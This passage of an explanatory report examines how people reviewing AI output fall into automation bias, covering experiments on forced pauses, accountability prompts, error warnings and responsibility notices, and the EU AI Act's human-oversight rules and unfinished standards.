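The evidence on whether time pressure increases reliance is mixed. Some researchers treat the increase as settled, and *Offloading Score* (2026) uses it to validate a measure of reliance on AI coding tools, on the reasoning that a good measure should give higher scores to people with one hour for a task than to people with four. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical, and Swaroop and colleagues cite another in which people who had already given an answer usually relied on the AI less if they had little time to reconsider. Perhaps hurried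 people keep whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the AI's.

### Forced pauses and counter-explanations

A workflow can also slow reviewers down only when they are likely to be careless. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and decided whether to switch. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower.

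For some participants, a rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation on the next problem, giving one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. At these moments of high trust, counter-explanations cut overreliance by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task and the AI, and made final decisions more accurate. Showing them on every problem helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason think people may read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear, which is also a risk with repeated approval requests.

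A counter-explanation gives people a reason for doubt, so it should increase their motivation to check. The researchers replaced it with a forced pause to find out whether slowing people down would be enough. When trust was above 8, the AI's answer appeared with a request to consider it carefully, and participants had to wait 10 seconds before deciding. They relied less on wrong answers and made better decisions. When trust was below 5, participants saw a message that the AI was thinking and waited 10 seconds for its answer. The researchers hoped the delay would make people take the answer more seriously, but it made no real difference.

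The result for the pause is promising but comes from one task, the science questions, with about 30 people in each group. The request to think carefully may explain part of the effect. Nobody had to pause on every problem, so the experiment doesn't show that pausing only when trust is high is better than always pausing.

The method would be difficult to apply at work because reviewers don't usually report their trust after each item or find out straight away whether they were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier answers, but none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

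These experiments provide even less evidence about the effect of a minimum time on its own. Srinivasan and Thomason imposed a 15-second minimum, but only alongside explanations supporting the AI's answer, so either could have caused the improvement. In theory a minimum time should help a little, because a reviewer who has to wait anyway loses less time by opening the policy. But she can also spend the wait reading her email. A long minimum on routine letters would mostly be a nuisance, and *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which users skimmed if there was too little friction and found it a needless burden if there was too much.

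### Why more time does not ensure more thought

Time spent is a poor measure of checking. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which had no time limit, the time people took was almost unrelated to their accuracy (r = 0.099, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). A weak correlation can hide a real benefit from extra time, because people spend longer on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by assigning times at random, and they found that extra time did help with errors that people could recognise.

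Reviewers can put in more effort and still check worse. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a fictitious bone disease in virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group believed the disease was life-threatening and accurate diagnoses would earn them a £4.50 bonus. The other believed the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

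At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it, but at high stakes they were not. The published odds ratios, 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the change in that ratio under high stakes, multiply to almost exactly 1, which means no relationship between time taken and sticking to the diagnosis. These estimates don't support Johnson's conclusion that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

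Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to verify their own judgments and fell back on the AI under pressure. That would explain why Vasconcelos and colleagues got the opposite result with mazes, where people could check the suggested path and higher pay reduced overreliance. The stakes may also have added pressure without adding motivation, since both groups rated correct diagnosis as equally important. Either way, two extra minutes will help little if a reviewer has nothing to check the answer against.

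### Dividing 240 minutes among 200 drafts

An invented example shows when unequal time pays off. The insurer gives a reviewer 240 minutes for 200 draft letters, of which 10 contain an error. If she spends t seconds on a letter with an error, her chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−t/120)

She finds 39 percent of errors if she spends one minute on each letter, 63 percent with two minutes and 86 percent with four, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. If she divides her time equally, she has 72 seconds for each letter and a 45 percent chance of catching each error, so she finds about 4.5 of the 10.

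Suppose software flags 50 letters as risky. She spends 216 seconds on each of those and 24 on each of the others, which also adds up to 240 minutes. Her chance of finding an error is 83 percent in a flagged letter and 18 percent in any other. If the flagged letters contain 8 of the errors, she finds 8 × 0.835 + 2 × 0.181, or about 7.0. If the flags are useless and the errors are spread evenly, the flagged letters contain 2.5 errors on average, and she finds 2.5 × 0.835 + 7.5 × 0.181, or about 3.4.

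| Division of time | Errors found if flagged letters hold 8 of 10 | Errors found if errors are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 72 s for every letter | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 216 s if flagged, 24 s if not | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 288 s if flagged, none if not | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Spending more time on flagged letters therefore helps only if the flags predict errors well. In this example, it finds more errors than equal time only if the flagged quarter of the letters contains more than about 41 percent of the errors. Skipping the unflagged letters would find only 0.3 more errors if the flags are good, and would miss more than one extra error if they are useless, so it is sensible to give every letter some time.

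In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the AI's confidence was a weak signal of its errors. Their accuracy figures imply that the low-confidence half of the cases contained 10 of the AI's 16 errors, when chance would have put 8 there. If the insurer's flags were no better than that, and it divided the 240 minutes in the same proportions as the experiment, the reviewer would find about 4.7 errors instead of 4.5. The researchers therefore had little reason to expect a large gain from shifting time between cases, even without anchoring.

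The insurer should have someone thoroughly check a random sample of flagged and unflagged letters and count the errors in each group before it shortens reviewers' time on "safe" letters. It should also find out what a reviewer can do in 24 seconds. On the smooth curve, she has an 18 percent chance of finding an error in that time, but if she needs two minutes to find the clause, her chance is close to zero unless the clause is already on the screen.

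## Accountability: experiments with flight simulators

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not bother to check. In the elaboration likelihood model, people think harder about a judgment when they feel responsible for it. An organisation might therefore use an accountability prompt, which tells reviewers that they will have to justify their decisions to someone. Much of the direct evidence on whether this makes people check automated advice comes from flight simulator experiments in the 1990s. The automation was far simpler than a language model, but the ways people failed to check it are familiar.

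### Omission and commission errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a baseline experiment with no accountability prompt. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

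Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that contradicted the map or gauges. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

The experiment measured two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the insurer's software highlights doubtful passages in draft letters. If it leaves the wrong thirty-day limit unmarked and the reviewer misses it as a result, she makes an omission error. If she follows its instruction to change a correct fourteen-day limit to thirty,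 even with clause 14.2 in front of her, she makes a commission error.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six events, so the events weren't hard to see. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of them. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved performance overall, because it was usually right.

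On average, students thought the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. But students who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and, especially, more commission errors (r = 0.66). They answered this question after the flights, so the correlations don't prove that shedding responsibility caused the errors, but they do make accountability an obvious remedy to try.

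The joystick task probably made the students more complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of such studies, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A reviewer who reads one letter at a time has fewer distractions than these students had, though a long queue may have a similar effect.

### What the students had to answer for

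In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar simulated flight and made groups of students accountable for different things. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who weren't accountable. Those accountable for how well they tracked the target or how fast they responded did not get the same benefit.

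A student who expects questions about the joystick has good reason to watch the target and let the aid monitor the gauges. Likewise, an insurer that holds its reviewers accountable for how many letters they clear gives them a reason to check less.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They thought students made commission errors partly because they failed to take in the contrary information and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was better than their own. Accountability should help more when people haven't looked at the other information than when they have looked and still trust the aid.

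Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, also found a benefit from accountability. They gave 52 students an aid for a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

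### Professional pilots

The result for professionals was less encouraging. Pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Afterwards the researchers compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

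*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka et al., 1996) reports the same pattern for students as well as pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka et al., 1996) also bases its conclusion on how accountable people felt, although its title suggests that accountability caused the improvement.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the experimenters could choose which pilots to make accountable but couldn't control which ones felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and check her instruments whatever anyone tells her. A pilot who has just checked everything may also find it easier to say she felt accountable.

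In an invented example, 20 pilots receive an accountability prompt and 20 don't. Each group includes ten conscientious pilots, who feel accountable and make one error each, and ten who don't feel accountable and make three errors each. Both groups average two errors, so the prompt has no effect. Yet across both groups, the pilots who feel accountable make a third as many errors as those who don't.

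The prompt may have failed because pilots already answer to their airline and to regulators, so an experimenter's questions add little. Students in a laboratory have no such duties. If this is right, a prompt should help most where reviewers assume nobody will look at their decisions.

When they explained their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. An insurance reviewer who explains on Friday why she passed a letter on Tuesday may sincerely recall opening the policy when she didn't. It is therefore safer to have her record each check as she makes it.

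### Tetlock's theory of accountability

The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed the best-known explanation of why accountability sometimes makes people think harder and sometimes doesn't. He assumes that people prefer to save mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed themselves, the easiest course is to agree with the audience. If they don't know what it thinks, they have to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If they have already taken a position, they spend most of their effort defending it.

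*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and the other half afterwards.

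Coders then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of capital punishment scored 1, someone who saw two sides without relating them scored 3, and someone who explained how the sides could be weighed against each other scored 5.

| Accountable to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion given first | Liberalism of opinion (1–7), thoughts written first |
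|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected a partner whose views they didn't know had the most complex thoughts. Those who knew their partner's views moved their opinions towards those views. Among people who had already given an opinion, accountability made thinking simpler, and they mostly wrote down reasons they were right.

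Everyone who was going to have a conversation learned of it before giving any opinion. So announcing accountability in advance is not enough if people then commit themselves before they think. Many review forms put "accept" or "reject" before the reasons, which encourages the reviewer to defend her choice. She is more likely to examine the letter if she has to record what she checked before giving her verdict.

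We can learn only so much about review from this experiment. More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate, and these political questions had no answer key. Even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity.

People moved towards their partner's opinion only when they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that these people had worked through the issue from the partner's point of view, which puts them on the central route in the two-route model. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that her manager is proud of the new AI system can think hard and still reach the conclusion the manager wants.

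Professionals conform too. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that managers who must report to someone else may judge an algorithm's advice partly by how much that person will value it.

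### When accountability helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and identified when accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought. People should learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They should not know the audience's views, but should believe that it is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should be interested in how they reached the judgment rather than in a particular result.

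Few organisations meet all these conditions by accident. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People who think an audience has no right to question them may defend their views more fiercely or stop trying.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the unknown audience is the hardest condition to arrange at work, because employees usually know whom they answer to. An insurer could approximate this condition by having someone from another team ask the questions. The reviewer would know that this person wanted correct letters, but not what the person thought of the AI system or of any one letter.

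It is fairer to hold reviewers accountable for process than for outcome, because an insurance reviewer, for example, controls whether she opens the policy but not whether a customer complains. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities better. But most of those experiments did not specify a good process, so participants had to find one they could defend. Organisations usually prescribe the process, so reviewers may follow a poor checklist faithfully and use it to justify their mistakes.

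Some experiments found no benefit. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) had people justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. In two experiments, this made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgments.

Accountability can also make judgment worse. According to Tetlock and Mellers in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, it can make people more easily distracted by information that has little bearing on the question, and more open to plausible but false arguments. Both are serious risks for people who review AI text. A reviewer who expects to justify her decision may look for reasons she can repeat, and a fluent draft contains many of them.

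Tetlock and Mellers also warn that accountability may change which errors people make without improving their ability to tell good cases from bad. Suppose Reviewer B from the earlier example, who accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, learns that she will be blamed for every wrong answer she accepts. She becomes stricter, but her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) stays at 1.8. If her cut-off moves by half a standard deviation, she will accept 78 percent of right answers and 15 percent of wrong ones. Out of 80 right and 20 wrong answers, she now accepts 3 wrong ones instead of 6, but rejects 17 right ones instead of 8.

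### A second person, a warning and a lesson

A colleague might serve as an audience for a reviewer, but the reviewer might also leave the checking to the colleague. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews in a shorter version of the simulated flight. In the crews, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

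The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each had a 54 percent chance of overlooking a wrong instruction, independently of each other, they would both overlook fewer than two of the six on average. The crews evidently didn't work like two independent checks; the co-pilot was busy with sums, and each member could assume that the other was watching. An insurer that wants an independent second check should have the two reviewers judge the letter separately.

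Skitka also varied the training and the display. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, while others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
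|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

The lesson about errors significantly reduced commission errors, but neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" did. Even after the lesson, participants followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report how often they followed correct ones, so some of the improvement may have come from ignoring the aid more often.

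None of these measures reduced omission errors. The word "Verify" appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it couldn't help when the aid gave none. Similarly, a warning attached to the passages an AI system has flagged won't lead a reviewer to an error in a passage the system hasn't flagged.

### Experiments with AI partners

Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, while the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. León, Chiou and Wilkins call the partner an AI agent in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to be the published version of the study.

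The experiment is only loosely related to review, since sharing more with a partner is different from catching its mistakes. The players who didn't expect an interview also thought that nobody was recording what they did, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two beliefs. Players who expected an interview did not report being significantly better prepared to justify their decisions, so their behaviour changed without a measurable change in how accountable they felt. In the pilot study, by contrast, feeling accountable predicted checking, and the instruction had no effect.

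A larger test is planned. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered two experiments with about 400 people each, to run until December 2027. Participants will forecast demand for products, some of them with an AI tool's help. The researchers will measure how far people move towards the tool's forecast:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI forecast − initial forecast)

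Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees the AI predict 140 and settles on 120 has given the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. The researchers will also measure the error in the final forecasts.

The registration contains no results. The planned experiment also tests a different kind of accountability from Tetlock's. Participants learn whether they or an outside analytics team are responsible for the AI's errors, but nobody asks them to justify a judgment. The follow-up experiment comes closer to Tetlock's because it will separate the effects of taking the blame, having one's performance monitored and being able to challenge the AI.

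So far, the evidence for accountability prompts in AI review comes mainly from studies of students using simple automation, and the result from professionals was discouraging. The prompts are still worth trying because they take little effort, provided their wording avoids the known ways they can backfire.

### Two sample prompts

The insurer could show its reviewers this message before they open a draft letter:

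> "Please compare each time limit and amount in this letter with the policy. Note the clause you used and anything you could not confirm, then choose accept, correct or reject. Each week a colleague from another team picks some accepted and some rejected letters at random and asks how the reviewer checked them. We ask because we want customers to get the right information."

The reviewer learns about the questions before she forms an opinion, and writes down her evidence before her verdict. She doesn't know what the colleague thinks of the letter, and the questions are about how she checked it. Because the colleague also looks at rejected letters, the reviewer can't protect herself by rejecting every letter.

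She has to make the same notes whichever verdict she chooses. This avoids a problem found in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on reviewing AI suggestions. When people who flagged an error also had to type in the correct value, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

The insurer must actually hold these conversations, or reviewers will soon learn to ignore the message. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, so the insurer should also measure whether reviewers are still catching errors months later.

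The following message, shown after the reviewer has clicked "accept", breaks nearly every condition:

> "You have approved this letter. You will have to justify your decision to the head of automation, who expects at least 95 percent of AI drafts to go out unchanged. You will be held responsible for any complaint."

It comes too late to affect her reading of the letter, so she can only defend what she has done. She also knows what her audience wants to hear, so approving the next letter is the safe choice. The threat about complaints instead pushes her to reject anything she might be blamed for, but it doesn't help her find the error. The tone matters too. Patil and colleagues point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, and that people respond badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent.

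## Warnings and responsibility notices: a recruiting dashboard and EU law

Many organisations show reviewers an on-screen notice that the AI can make mistakes, or that the user is responsible for the decision, but never question them about individual decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared these two messages in a hiring task. They treated automation bias as peripheral processing, with the AI's recommendation as the cue, and expected either message to move people towards the central route.

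### The recruiting dashboard

Most of the 93 participants were psychology students, and ten had some experience in human resources. They played recruiters filling two posts, and had up to ten minutes per post to choose five of ten applicants. A mock AI dashboard had scored the applicants, with three deliberate errors for each post. Two applicants had good scores although they did not meet an essential requirement, and one had a poor score because the dashboard had not recognised the academic title "Magister".

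The front page showed the scores and a few keywords. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile, with more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. After these came a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. Participants could choose from the front page alone, but only the profiles revealed the errors. To measure checking, software recorded the time spent, clicks and pages visited at each level.

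All participants read basic instructions, and a third of them read nothing more. Another third also read how the AI had calculated the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was "essential to verify the dashboard's assessment". The rest read that EU data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also read that they were therefore "obligated to verify" the assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The main difference between the two messages was the reason for checking, which was either that the AI might be wrong or that the law required it.

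| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages visited, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Time on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

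Participants who visited more detail pages tended to choose a larger number of suitable applicants (r = 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second). But participants decided for themselves how much to check, so abler participants may simply have checked more and chosen better.

The error warning increased some kinds of checking, but only 4 of the 18 checking measures differed significantly between warned participants and the group with basic instructions. For the first post, warned participants visited more detail pages, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). For the second, the only significant differences were in how much they checked the chatbot transcripts (d = 0.55 to 0.64). Reading the transcripts was of little use because the errors were in the profiles, and time spent on the transcripts was only weakly related to good choices. Warned participants spent less time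 on the main profile pages, though this difference was not significant.

The warning didn't significantly improve participants' choices. All groups chose, on average, more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, against 3.72), but two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had checked.

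Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the front page condensed the data. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the front page (106 seconds against 181 for the first post), but did about as much checking elsewhere and chose equally well. They may have spent less time there because one number is quicker to read than three. The researchers advise against single scores, but their results give this little support.

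### Why the responsibility notice may have failed

The experiment was too small to show that the notice has no effect. With about 31 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. For the first post, the 95 percent interval for the notice's effect runs from 3.9 fewer detail pages to 8.2 more. That range includes the 6.9 extra pages in the warned group, so the results don't establish that a warning works better than a notice either.

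If the notice really is weaker, it may be because people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little, as Kupfer and colleagues point out. They also suggest that the notice made participants responsible for the outcome rather than the process, although it included a statement that they would be asked about their reasoning.

The notice also didn't say who would ask those questions, so participants had no particular reason to expect the well-informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. They may have expected only another questionnaire, and nobody actually asked them to justify anything.

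Chaiken's idea that people stop checking once they feel confident enough suggests a further reason. A warning about errors lowers recruiters' confidence in the score, but a legal duty gives them no reason to doubt it. A recruiter who already trusts the score may feel that a quick look fulfils the duty.

Participants who read the notice agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for basic instructions). But their checking, as measured by the software, did not increase significantly. An employer that surveyed its recruiters about their sense of responsibility could therefore get reassuring answers even if their behavior had not changed.

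### Warnings about AI error in a medical task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in a task where the evidence was always in view, rather than a few clicks away as in the dashboard experiment. Participants imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented rare disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. Participants classified 60 samples with an AI's label of "positive" or "negative" above each picture, and then 25 more without the AI.

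The AI mislabelled 10 of the 60 samples, all with the same close mixture of cells. These samples were 40 percent dark in the first experiment and 60 percent dark in the other two. The AI always correctly labelled the reverse mixture, which was about equally close.

In the first experiment, each of the 175 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or neither statement. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased and wrong recommendations. The third, with 243 people, used the same warning and added a group that worked without AI. The table gives the participants' error rates.

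| Experiment and message | Samples the AI got wrong | Mirror-image samples the AI got right | Same mixture the AI got wrong, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
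| 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the group told the error rate ("20% wrong") did best, but it did significantly better only than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It didn't differ significantly from the group told the accuracy ("80% correct"). Vicente and Matute recommend highlighting the error rate, which is sensible and takes no extra effort, but there is little evidence that it works better than stating the accuracy.

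The general warning cut errors from 30 to 17 percent in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across participants in both experiments, the error rate averaged about 32 percent without the warning and 24 percent with it. Warned participants therefore still followed roughly a quarter of the wrong recommendations, while people without AI made almost no errors on those samples.

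Unwarned participants in the third experiment also made the AI's mistake significantly more often than people who had never used the AI, even after the AI was gone. Warned participants did not, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning protected them. That is plausible, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The warnings did not make people reject much more correct advice. Error rates on the mirror-image samples differed by at most two percentage points between warned and unwarned groups, so where a warning worked, it seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad rather than just making them suspicious. This may not hold for harder tasks. Anyone who doubted the AI's label could look at the picture and see the right answer, but a recruiter who doubts a score may have no quick way to test it and may turn down a good applicant.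 Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Participants also knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, but this evidently did not ensure that they recognised a particular mistake. In the first experiment, those who had read no figure put the AI's error rate at 22 percent on average. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true rate of 17 percent, yet they made the most errors when the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, participants who had noticed errors estimated the rate at about 20 percent, whether or not they had read the warning.

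*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes a distinction that helps explain this. In "weak" automation bias, people follow the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and in the "strong" form they follow it despite having seen that evidence. A reminder to check, like accountability, should be less effective against the strong form. In the tissue task, the contradicting evidence was right below the label, so many of the remaining errors probably came from strong automation bias, though nobody tracked where participants looked.

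### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Awareness of automation bias is also a legal matter in the European Union. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and hiring is among the uses it treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rules on human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also deliver the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

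- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer.

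A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter, given how little a second crew member helped in Skitka's flight simulator. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match can do great harm in those areas.

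None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law.

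The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to support its development. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies. But in Skitka's study, a lesson about typical errors reduced commission errors, so companies that cut training may lose that benefit.

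### Awareness and checking

The law is right to address automation bias, and some evidence supports making people aware of it. The error warning led recruiters to look at more pages, and in two of the three medical experiments, warned participants followed fewer wrong recommendations. But awareness had no measurable effect on the recruiters' choices and didn't reliably protect people in the medical task. Article 14 doesn't set a measure of whether overseers check or how many errors they catch.

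A provider might therefore put a sentence about automation bias in the manual and claim to have met that part of the article. A deployer could add a notice that the recruiter is responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues tested almost exactly that notice, including the legal reference, and found no significant improvement in checking or choices. An override button likewise only helps a recruiter who has already noticed that the score is wrong.

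In Article 14's defence, a general law can't prescribe one oversight method for hiring, medical devices and border control. The article instead requires measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A fixed target could also backfire, since a recruiter required to stop 90 percent of errors could comply by rejecting nearly every recommendation. The awareness clause is only part of the article, and a regulator could argue that people are not overseeing a system "effectively" if they almost never catch its mistakes, even if the manual warns about automation bias.

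That argument would still need a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. The most direct test is to count how many known errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. The Act leaves such details largely to technical standards.

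### The unfinished standards

A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the standards will strongly influence what companies do. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

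By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had been published. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and public consultation on the German edition closed on 7 October 2026. The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", as well as mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other in biometric identification.

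A section on testing is a promising addition to what Article 14 requires, but the two sections on automation bias are at most a page long together. If the final version lets a provider pass by showing that overseers know what automation bias is, the test will miss the problem that Vicente and Matute found, since their participants knew the AI made mistakes and still followed many of them.

Outsiders have had limited insight into how these choices are made. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for a more open process. Companies that don't want to wait can consult national advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, but following it doesn't bring the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

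## Judging before seeing the AI's answer: physicians and heart sounds

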